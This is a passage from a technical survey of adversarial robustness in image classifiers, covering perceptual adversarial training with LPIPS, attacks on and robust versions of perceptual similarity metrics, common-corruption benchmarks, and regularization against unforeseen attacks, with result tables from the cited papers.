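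The stronger argument for LPIPS is that, unlike the Lp norms, it gives different kinds of attack similar distances when people notice them about equally often. A single moderate LPIPS limit can therefore cover noise, warps and recolouring.

### Results on attacks absent from training

On ImageNet-100, PAT more than doubled the best union accuracy of any network trained on a single attack. These are Laidlaw and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 networks, in percent, with union accuracy covering the five attacks from L∞ to ReColorAdv:

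| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| One of the five at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

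Most of the gain over L2 training is in accuracy against warping and recolouring. The AlexNet version doubles union accuracy and matches or beats L2 training in every column except JPEG, where it is slightly worse. But a network trained on L∞ attacks is still more accurate against them, at 55.7%.

The CIFAR-10 results are less one-sided. There, union accuracy covers four attacks, without JPEG, and PAT competes with the avg and max methods, which trained on all four:

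| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, avg | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, max | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Self-bounded PAT only ties with max training in union accuracy, but it trains on none of the attacks and takes a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version's union accuracy is six points higher, but it misclassifies 28% of unaltered images. Both versions are about 20 points less accurate against L∞ attacks than a network trained on those attacks.

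Both versions also beat specialist networks on some attacks. The AlexNet version has 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on StAdv itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the specialists had trained on changes that were too small. When they doubled the size limits on those changes, the StAdv specialist reached 76.1% and the recolouring specialist 81.2%, both well above PAT.

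### How much depends on the training limit

The union accuracy of PAT on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to the size of the changes used in training:

| PAT version | LPIPS limit | Unaltered | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded | 0.4 | 84.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Self-bounded | 0.5 | 82.4 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| Self-bounded, projected back to the limit | 0.5 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
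| AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

Lowering the self-bounded limit by a fifth cuts union accuracy by more than three quarters, almost entirely because protection against warping collapses. Projecting the training images back to the limit has a similar effect, so much of PAT's robustness comes from training on images that exceed the limit.

A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to find the right limit. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, measured the LPIPS distances of the test attacks and cite them as the reason for giving the self-bounded version a lower limit than the AlexNet version. The attacks supplied no training examples, but they influenced the design, so they were not fully unforeseen.

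The same measurements show that PAT protects against some changes outside its nominal set. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack has a distance of 0.88 as measured by a PAT-trained network, above the self-bounded training limit of 0.5. With AlexNet, the average is 1.13 and the limit is 1.0. The robustness therefore can't come simply from training on a set that contains all the test attacks.

### LPA and random corruptions

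LPA defeats PAT almost completely. When LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, is limited to 0.5, the best PAT-trained networks keep only 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. So although PAT trains on LPIPS changes, it leaves networks highly vulnerable to attacks within the LPIPS limit, and its success against narrower attacks does not show that it protects against other equally visible changes. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) later improved PAT's accuracy on LPIPS-based attacks by 21% by adding a penalty on how much the network's internal features vary.

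Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all ImageNet-100 images vulnerable to L2 attacks or StAdv were also vulnerable to LPA, and took this as a sign that the LPIPS set covers both. This is weak evidence because LPA fools these networks on almost every image, so the overlap would be large whatever the sets contained.

They also tested PAT on common corruptions, using a score called relative mCE. It measures how much a network's error rises when images are corrupted, compared with the rise for AlexNet, and lower is better:

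| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| L∞ attacks | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| L2 attacks | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 0.49 | 0.39 |

PAT has the lowest scores overall, although L2 training does better on CIFAR-10 noise. But the score counts only the rise in errors, which favours networks that already make many errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version of PAT has a clean accuracy 13 points below the L2-trained network's. The difference in score is too small to plausibly make up for that, so PAT almost certainly misclassifies more corrupted images in total.

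### Whether the distance measure is what helps

PAT differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways: it uses LPIPS, and it uses a penalty where PGD has a strict limit. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argued that the penalty matters more. They replaced LPIPS with the plain L2 size of the change:

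$$\max_\delta\; L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

Their attack takes five steps. It starts with a small λ to find a damaging change, then raises λ and shortens its steps to make the change smaller. The attack takes about half as long as an ordinary ten-step PGD attack.

They tuned the training methods to similar clean accuracy and tested each network on attacks that it had not trained on, along with random noise and blur. The averages cover seven kinds of change on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet-100:

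| Dataset and training | Unaltered | StAdv | Unseen changes, average | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 attacks | 78.6 | 19.7 | 47.7 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT | 80.3 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 penalty | 80.4 | 41.6 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 attacks | 70.1 | 16.6 | 33.4 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT | 70.1 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 penalty | 70.0 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 8.9 |

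The L2 penalty beats PAT on average for both datasets. It also provides most of PAT's protection against warping, which had looked like the clearest benefit of a perceptual distance. These results seriously weaken the claim that PAT works because LPIPS resembles human vision, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the distance measure. PAT's penalty starts only beyond a limit, while the L2 penalty applies to changes of any size. Azizmalayeri and Rohban also reported averages rather than union accuracy, the measure used for PAT's main result.

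They suggest that LPIPS makes training focus on the wrong pixels. Its layers respond mainly to the object in a photograph, so changes to the background add less to the LPIPS distance that limits the attacker. On CIFAR-10, object pixels changed on average 1.42 times as much as background pixels with LPIPS, and 1.69 times as much with L2.

Why the penalty helps is less clear. With a fixed λ, the attack makes large changes to images that the network classifies confidently and almost none to images it already gets wrong. But when Azizmalayeri and Rohban imitated this by giving L2 PGD four different limits, the average rose only from 47.7% to 48.6%. They also point out that at the best attack for a given limit ε, the rate at which the loss grows with the limit equals λ:

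$$\frac{\partial L^{\epsilon}}{\partial \epsilon}=\lambda$$

A low rate should mean that slightly larger attacks do little extra damage. Their own network had the lowest measured rate, at 0.38. But PAT had a higher rate than an L∞-trained network (0.76 versus 0.63) and still did much better on unseen changes, so the rate doesn't reliably predict transfer.

### Fooling LPIPS

An attacker can fool LPIPS too, because a neural network calculates it. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) showed two kinds of this failure before PAT existed.

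In the first, images that look completely different have a small LPIPS distance. Kettunen and colleagues made a photograph more like an unrelated picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original equal to that of a slightly noisy copy. The result was about 16 times as far from the original in L2 distance as the noisy copy. A perturbation set with this flaw can contain images that show something other than what the original shows, and a classifier trained on it may learn to ignore real differences, as in the digit experiments described earlier.

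In the second, images that look almost identical have a large LPIPS distance. A small L2 change pushed the distance to about three times the average between unrelated images in the dataset. PAT's training does not cover changes like this, even though people would hardly see them.

Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, rescaling and colour changes to both images and averages the distance over many such versions. One attack then reached only 3 times the L2 distance of the noisy copy, and the other reached only 0.63 times the average distance between unrelated images. Random transformations had failed to protect classifiers, but Kettunen and colleagues argue that a distance is harder to fool because the attacker must control all the activations, not just the final output.

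*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) likewise found that changes people can't see often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third. Recent papers on attacks are cautious about such metrics. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because they can disagree on adversarial images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* treats a lower LPIPS distance as evidence only that the measured distortion is smaller, not that it is invisible.

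### Making the distance robust

Researchers have also adversarially trained the distance measure itself. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) first showed that L∞ changes of up to 0.05 could push the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but this is doubtful because people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed smaller L∞ changes, of 8/255 (0.031), in 39% of pairs.

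R-LPIPS learns its channel weights from human judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. During training, an attacker alters one of the distorted images. On one group of distortions, L∞ attacks of size 8/255 reduced agreement with human judgements from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

The researchers then attacked PAT networks on CIFAR-10 with a version of LPA limited by R-LPIPS. Compared with ordinary LPA, accuracy fell from 2.1% to 0.0% for self-bounded PAT and from 9.8% to 0.2% for the AlexNet version. Both attacks used a limit of 0.5, but R-LPIPS gave much smaller distances than LPIPS to the L∞ changes in the first experiment, so the same limit may allow larger changes. This could explain some of the drop.

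LipSim adds a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built it from layers that can never increase the L2 distance between two inputs, and scaled the final feature vector f(x) to length 1. The distance is one minus the inner product of two such vectors, which gives

$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|=|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle|\le\|\delta\|_2$$

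A small L2 change therefore can't produce a large distance, which limits the second failure that Kettunen and colleagues found. The inequality doesn't rule out the first failure, because it sets no minimum distance between images that look different.

LipSim is trained to imitate DreamSim, a metric that combines three large vision networks. Both were tested on predicting which of two images people find more similar to a third. An L2 attack of size 2 reduced DreamSim's accuracy from 96.2% to 0.9% and LipSim's from 85.6% to 72.2%. The provable results cover much smaller changes. At an L2 size of 108/255, the best LipSim version was provably correct on 25.4% of cases.

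A more accurate robust metric came from models that were not designed to measure similarity. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adversarially trained the image half of CLIP on L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and compared images by its output. They used the same test of human judgements, with attacks of 4/255 for L∞ and 3 for L2:

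| Metric | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised agreement with people by five points. The researchers suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. The protection also extended from L∞ to L2 attacks. On BAPPS, a harder collection of small distorted image patches, the same metric was only 26.8% accurate under L∞ attack and 15.8% under L2 attack, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

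Croce and colleagues tested their metrics on judging similarity, retrieving images and filtering unsafe ones, not on training classifiers. Using one of these metrics in PAT might avoid some of LPIPS's blind spots, but Azizmalayeri and Rohban's results give reason to doubt that a better metric alone would add much robustness.

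## Noise, blur, weather and other random corruptions

Snow, a shaky camera or heavy file compression can degrade a photograph without anyone trying to fool a classifier. Researchers imitate such changes with common corruptions, which a program draws at random, without using any information about the network. Accuracy on corruptions is an average over these draws, while robust accuracy counts an image only if the network withstands every allowed change:

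$$\text{corruptions: }\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\quad\text{attacks: }\;P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\delta\in S\big)$$

Although adversarial training targets only attacks, it also helps a lot against random noise and somewhat against blur. But it usually makes networks worse at handling fog and low contrast.

### How the benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities:

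- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The snow and fog in these datasets are random, though some attack benchmarks use versions optimized to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four extra corruption types for tuning.

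The simplest score is average accuracy over all types and severities. Mean corruption error (mCE) instead divides a network's error on each corruption by that of a reference network, usually AlexNet, so that hard corruptions don't dominate:

$$\text{mCE}=\operatorname{mean}_{c}\left(\frac{\bar E_c}{\bar R_c}\right)$$

where Ē_c is the network's error rate on corruption c, averaged over the five severities, and R̄_c is the same average for the reference network. Relative mCE, the score used for PAT in the previous section, compares only the rise in errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It misclassifies fewer corrupted images than AlexNet, but mainly because it starts from fewer errors on clean ones.

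Every image in the published ImageNet-C files has slight JPEG compression in addition to its intended corruption, and this can greatly change a network's measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images. Its accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise was 57% when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

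### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are simply the nearest of the errors that a network also makes under random noise. Their argument is easiest to follow for a classifier with a flat decision boundary at an L2 distance d from an image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The image then moves towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ, however many pixel values there are.
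2. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1, the decision boundary is only 0.23 away from the original image in L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical L2 size of σ√3,072, or 5.54. So even when the error rate under random noise is low, an attacker can succeed with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise.

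Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the distances the formula predicted with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find. The two were close for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, and its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise implied.

The formula can also miss nearby errors. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

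The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to noisy images instead of clean ones. For an error set of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. To keep a typical noisy copy at σ = 0.1 more than 0.5 from any error, a classifier would have to misclassify fewer than about three in ten million copies.

If robustness to attacks and robustness to noise are linked, defences that fail against attacks should also fail in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. They recommend corruption tests as an easy check for gradient masking. Training on noise also helps against attacks. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial image problem with almost unlimited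 training data. They found adversarial examples almost everywhere, but training with Gaussian noise sharply reduced their number.

Resistance to attacks and resistance to random corruptions do not always go together. The L∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which relies on thresholds, had 78.2% accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a Tiny-ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that later attacks broke, changed its answer 41% less often between versions of an image with slight random changes.

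### Why fog and contrast get worse

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy by corruption type on CIFAR-10-C, using a slightly different list of 15 types. It compared L∞ adversarial training with two kinds of data augmentation, Gaussian noise and a version of AutoAugment (a learned mixture of image operations) without brightness and contrast changes.

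| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
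| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| **Average over 15 types** | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| **mCE, lower is better** | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by almost four points but worsens mean corruption error (mCE), which here divides the network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error. The ordinary network misclassifies 5% of bright images and the adversarially trained network 13%, a ratio of 2.6 that weighs heavily in the score. The adversarially trained network makes almost as many errors on unaltered images, so brightness itself is not the problem.

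In Ford and colleagues' results, fog reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than the ordinary network's. The adversarially trained network trailed by 8 points in the lightest fog (86.8% against 94.9%) and by 32 points in the heaviest (44.2% against 76.6%). The gap for changes in contrast also grew, from 8 points to 30.

Yin and colleagues explained the pattern with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. High frequencies carry fine detail, and low frequencies carry gradual changes across the image. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it contains far more high-frequency content than photographs do. Blur mainly removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

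To find out which frequencies matter to a network, they added one wave pattern U at a time, with a fixed L2 size v and a random sign r:

$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The indices i and j select the frequency. With v = 4 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the added noise was confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training apparently lead networks to ignore fine detail and depend more on the gradual changes that fog and low contrast disturb.

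Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise did not help with fog. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because most of a photograph's content is there. The pattern may also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

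### Small limits work best

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that it lowered ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. On a larger network, accuracy on foggy images fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

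Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used existing robust networks without adjusting the attack limit. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with different limits. On CIFAR-10-C, the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training, while a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. L2 training did slightly better still, with the best average at a fifth of the customary radius of 0.5:

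| Corruption | No attack | L2 limit 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| **Average over 15 types** | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

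Larger limits reduce clean accuracy, and accuracy on most corruptions falls with it. At a limit of 0.1, clean accuracy is still 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. This small limit also improves the network's confidence estimates. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, falls from 16.6% to 10.5% on corrupted images.

Most of the gain comes from noise. Average accuracy on the three noise types rises from 53% to 82%, while accuracy on the other twelve corruption types rises only from 80% to 84%. The average therefore depends on how many types of noise the benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures how much robustness to one corruption overlaps with robustness to another, and argues that these overlaps affect the quality of the robustness estimate.

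Training within a radius of 0.1 helps even though most of these corruptions have an L2 size between 1 and 13. Ford and colleagues argue that moving the nearest errors further away also makes errors rarer among large random changes, which would explain the improvement.

Training a network on Gaussian noise of one strength can leave it with higher loss on weaker noise, a problem that adversarial training avoids. In high dimensions, nearly all noise of a given strength has almost the same L2 size, about 2.8 for σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Training on it lowers the average loss at that distance but doesn't guarantee low loss at smaller distances. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way had its lowest loss at almost exactly the training noise level. Leaving half of each batch free of noise largely fixed this and raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%.

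### Perturbing activations and mixing augmentations

Kireev and colleagues also simplified LPIPS training. PAT searches for an altered image whose activations stay close to those of the original. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), changes the activations directly:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta^{(1)},\dots,\tilde\delta^{(L)}} \ell\big(g_L(\cdots g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})\cdots+\tilde\delta^{(L)})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta^{(l)}\|_2\le\varepsilon_l$$

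Here g₁ to g_L are the network's layers, and each change δ̃ has its own limit. RLAT drops the requirement that some real image produce the altered activations, so a single gradient step is enough. Training with RLAT took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 for PAT and 1.3 for ordinary L2 adversarial training.

They compared these methods with AugMix, which blends several randomly chosen chains of image operations. The version below also penalizes different outputs for different blends of the same image. Scores are average accuracy on corrupted images:

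| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| L2 attacks | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 85.0 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with penalty, plus RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

RLAT improves on L2 training by less than a point. On ImageNet-100, choosing a small perturbation limit mostly removes the harm from adversarial training, but neither method gains much over ordinary training. AugMix does far better on both datasets, and adding RLAT to it gains another one or two points. The comparison slightly favours augmentation, because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, and Rusak and colleagues note that AugMix's operation for reducing the number of colour levels produces images that resemble JPEG artefacts.

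As of 2021, adversarial training was useful when added to augmentation, but on its own it worked much less well than augmentation did. The gap was still wide in Jiang and Singh's 2024 tests on CIFAR-10.

*Generalist++* (2025) tries to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by training three copies of a network, one on unaltered images, one on L∞ attacks and one on L2 attacks. A fourth copy holds a running average of their weights, and the three regularly restart from that average. The paper reports strong transfer to unseen perturbations.

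### Noise chosen by an adversary

Rusak and colleagues developed a method between random augmentation and adversarial training. In adversarial noise training (ANT), an adversary chooses the distribution of the noise, but chance determines the noise that each image receives:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big],\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

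A small generator network with weights φ turns Gaussian noise into new noise δ and is trained to raise the classifier's loss. The generator never receives the image, so it can't tailor the noise to that image. In the basic version, it also treats every pixel independently, so it can't produce the coordinated patterns that make ordinary attacks so effective.

Half of each batch stays unaltered, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to that noise. The researchers regularly replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch, because an old one can get stuck on a single kind of noise.

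Even this restricted adversary finds noise that is much more effective than random Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise needed an L2 size of 39 to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on a typical ImageNet image, while the learned noise needed about 16. After ANT, Gaussian noise needed a size of 137 and the learned noise needed 95.

On ImageNet-C, the results were:

| Training | Unaltered | All corruptions | Without noise types |
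|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT, 3 × 3 patterns | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ANT, 3 × 3 patterns, and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training with well-tuned Gaussian noise provides most of the benefit of adversarial noise training (ANT). On corruptions other than noise, ANT improves on Gaussian noise by at most 0.6 points, and AugMix beats both. Letting ANT's noise generator produce small local patterns helped with snow, which the patterns resemble. Adding training images repainted in the style of artworks gave the best overall result but lowered accuracy on clean images by two points.

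ANT also gives a little protection against adversarial attacks. Under L∞ changes of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, the ordinary network was 18.1% accurate, the ANT-trained network 28.6%, and the adversarially trained network 58.5%.

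## Regularizing against unknown attacks and updating for new ones

Developers can't train on an attack that nobody has invented yet, but they can make a network less sensitive to input changes in general and retrain it once a new attack appears. In 2022, Dai and colleagues worked out when reducing sensitivity should succeed and used the result to design a training penalty.

### From the training attack to a larger one

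Their theory bounds how much higher a network's risk can be on a target set of perturbations T than on a source set S. The defender trains on S, and T contains S plus the other perturbations the attacker can use at test time. The risk of a network f on a set is its average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in that set for each image.

To do this, it splits the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g that turns the features into scores. The variation of h over a set N is the expected largest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image:

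$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\big\|h(a)-h(b)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Suppose that moving the features by one unit moves the scores by at most σ, and that moving the scores by one unit changes the loss by at most ρ. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The argument is short:

1. For each image, take the most damaging version in T and any version in S. Both lie in T, so the distance between their features is at most the largest distance within T.
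2. The losses on these two versions therefore differ by at most ρσ times that distance.
3. The worst loss in S is at least as high as the loss on the version chosen from S. Averaging over images gives the bound.

The defender can't measure variation over T without knowing T. The theory therefore assumes an expansion function s, which rises from s(0) = 0 without a jump there and satisfies V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the network could learn. With this assumption,

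$$L_T(f)\;\le\;L_S(f)+\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

For linear features the assumption is easy to check, because doubling a change doubles its effect on the features. Suppose a defender trains on CIFAR-10 with L2 changes of up to 0.5, and the attacker can also make L∞ changes of up to 8/255. These can have L2 sizes of up to 1.74, about 3.5 times the training limit, so s(v) = 3.5v works. If ρ = σ = 1, the source risk is 0.8, and the source variation is 0.2, then the target risk is at most 0.8 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. Halving the variation without raising the source risk lowers this bound to 1.15.

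The assumption also fails if the source contains only the unaltered image, because its variation is then zero for every network, including networks that any attack can fool. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists between Lp balls for linear features, provided that the features don't respond too unevenly to different directions of change. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks for each source norm. In all four pairs of source and target they tried, the target variation stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging for L2 and L∞ changes, but they did not measure warping, where the penalty later brought its largest gains. They also caution that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

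### What the penalty gains and costs

An expansion function never decreases, so lowering the source variation lowers the bound even if nobody knows the function's exact form. Dai and colleagues therefore added the source variation to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{a\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(a),y_i)+\lambda\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,S(x_i)}\big\|h(a)-h(b)\big\|_2\Big]$$

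This method is called adversarial training with variation regularization (AT-VR). PGD computes the second term for an Lp ball by altering two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to its output scores.

The table shows accuracy with and without the penalty. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each attack column counts an image only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack, and the union includes recolouring.

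| Network and training attack | λ | Unaltered | Training attack | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
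| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, L∞ | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, L∞ | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.1 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 42.4 | 31.8 |

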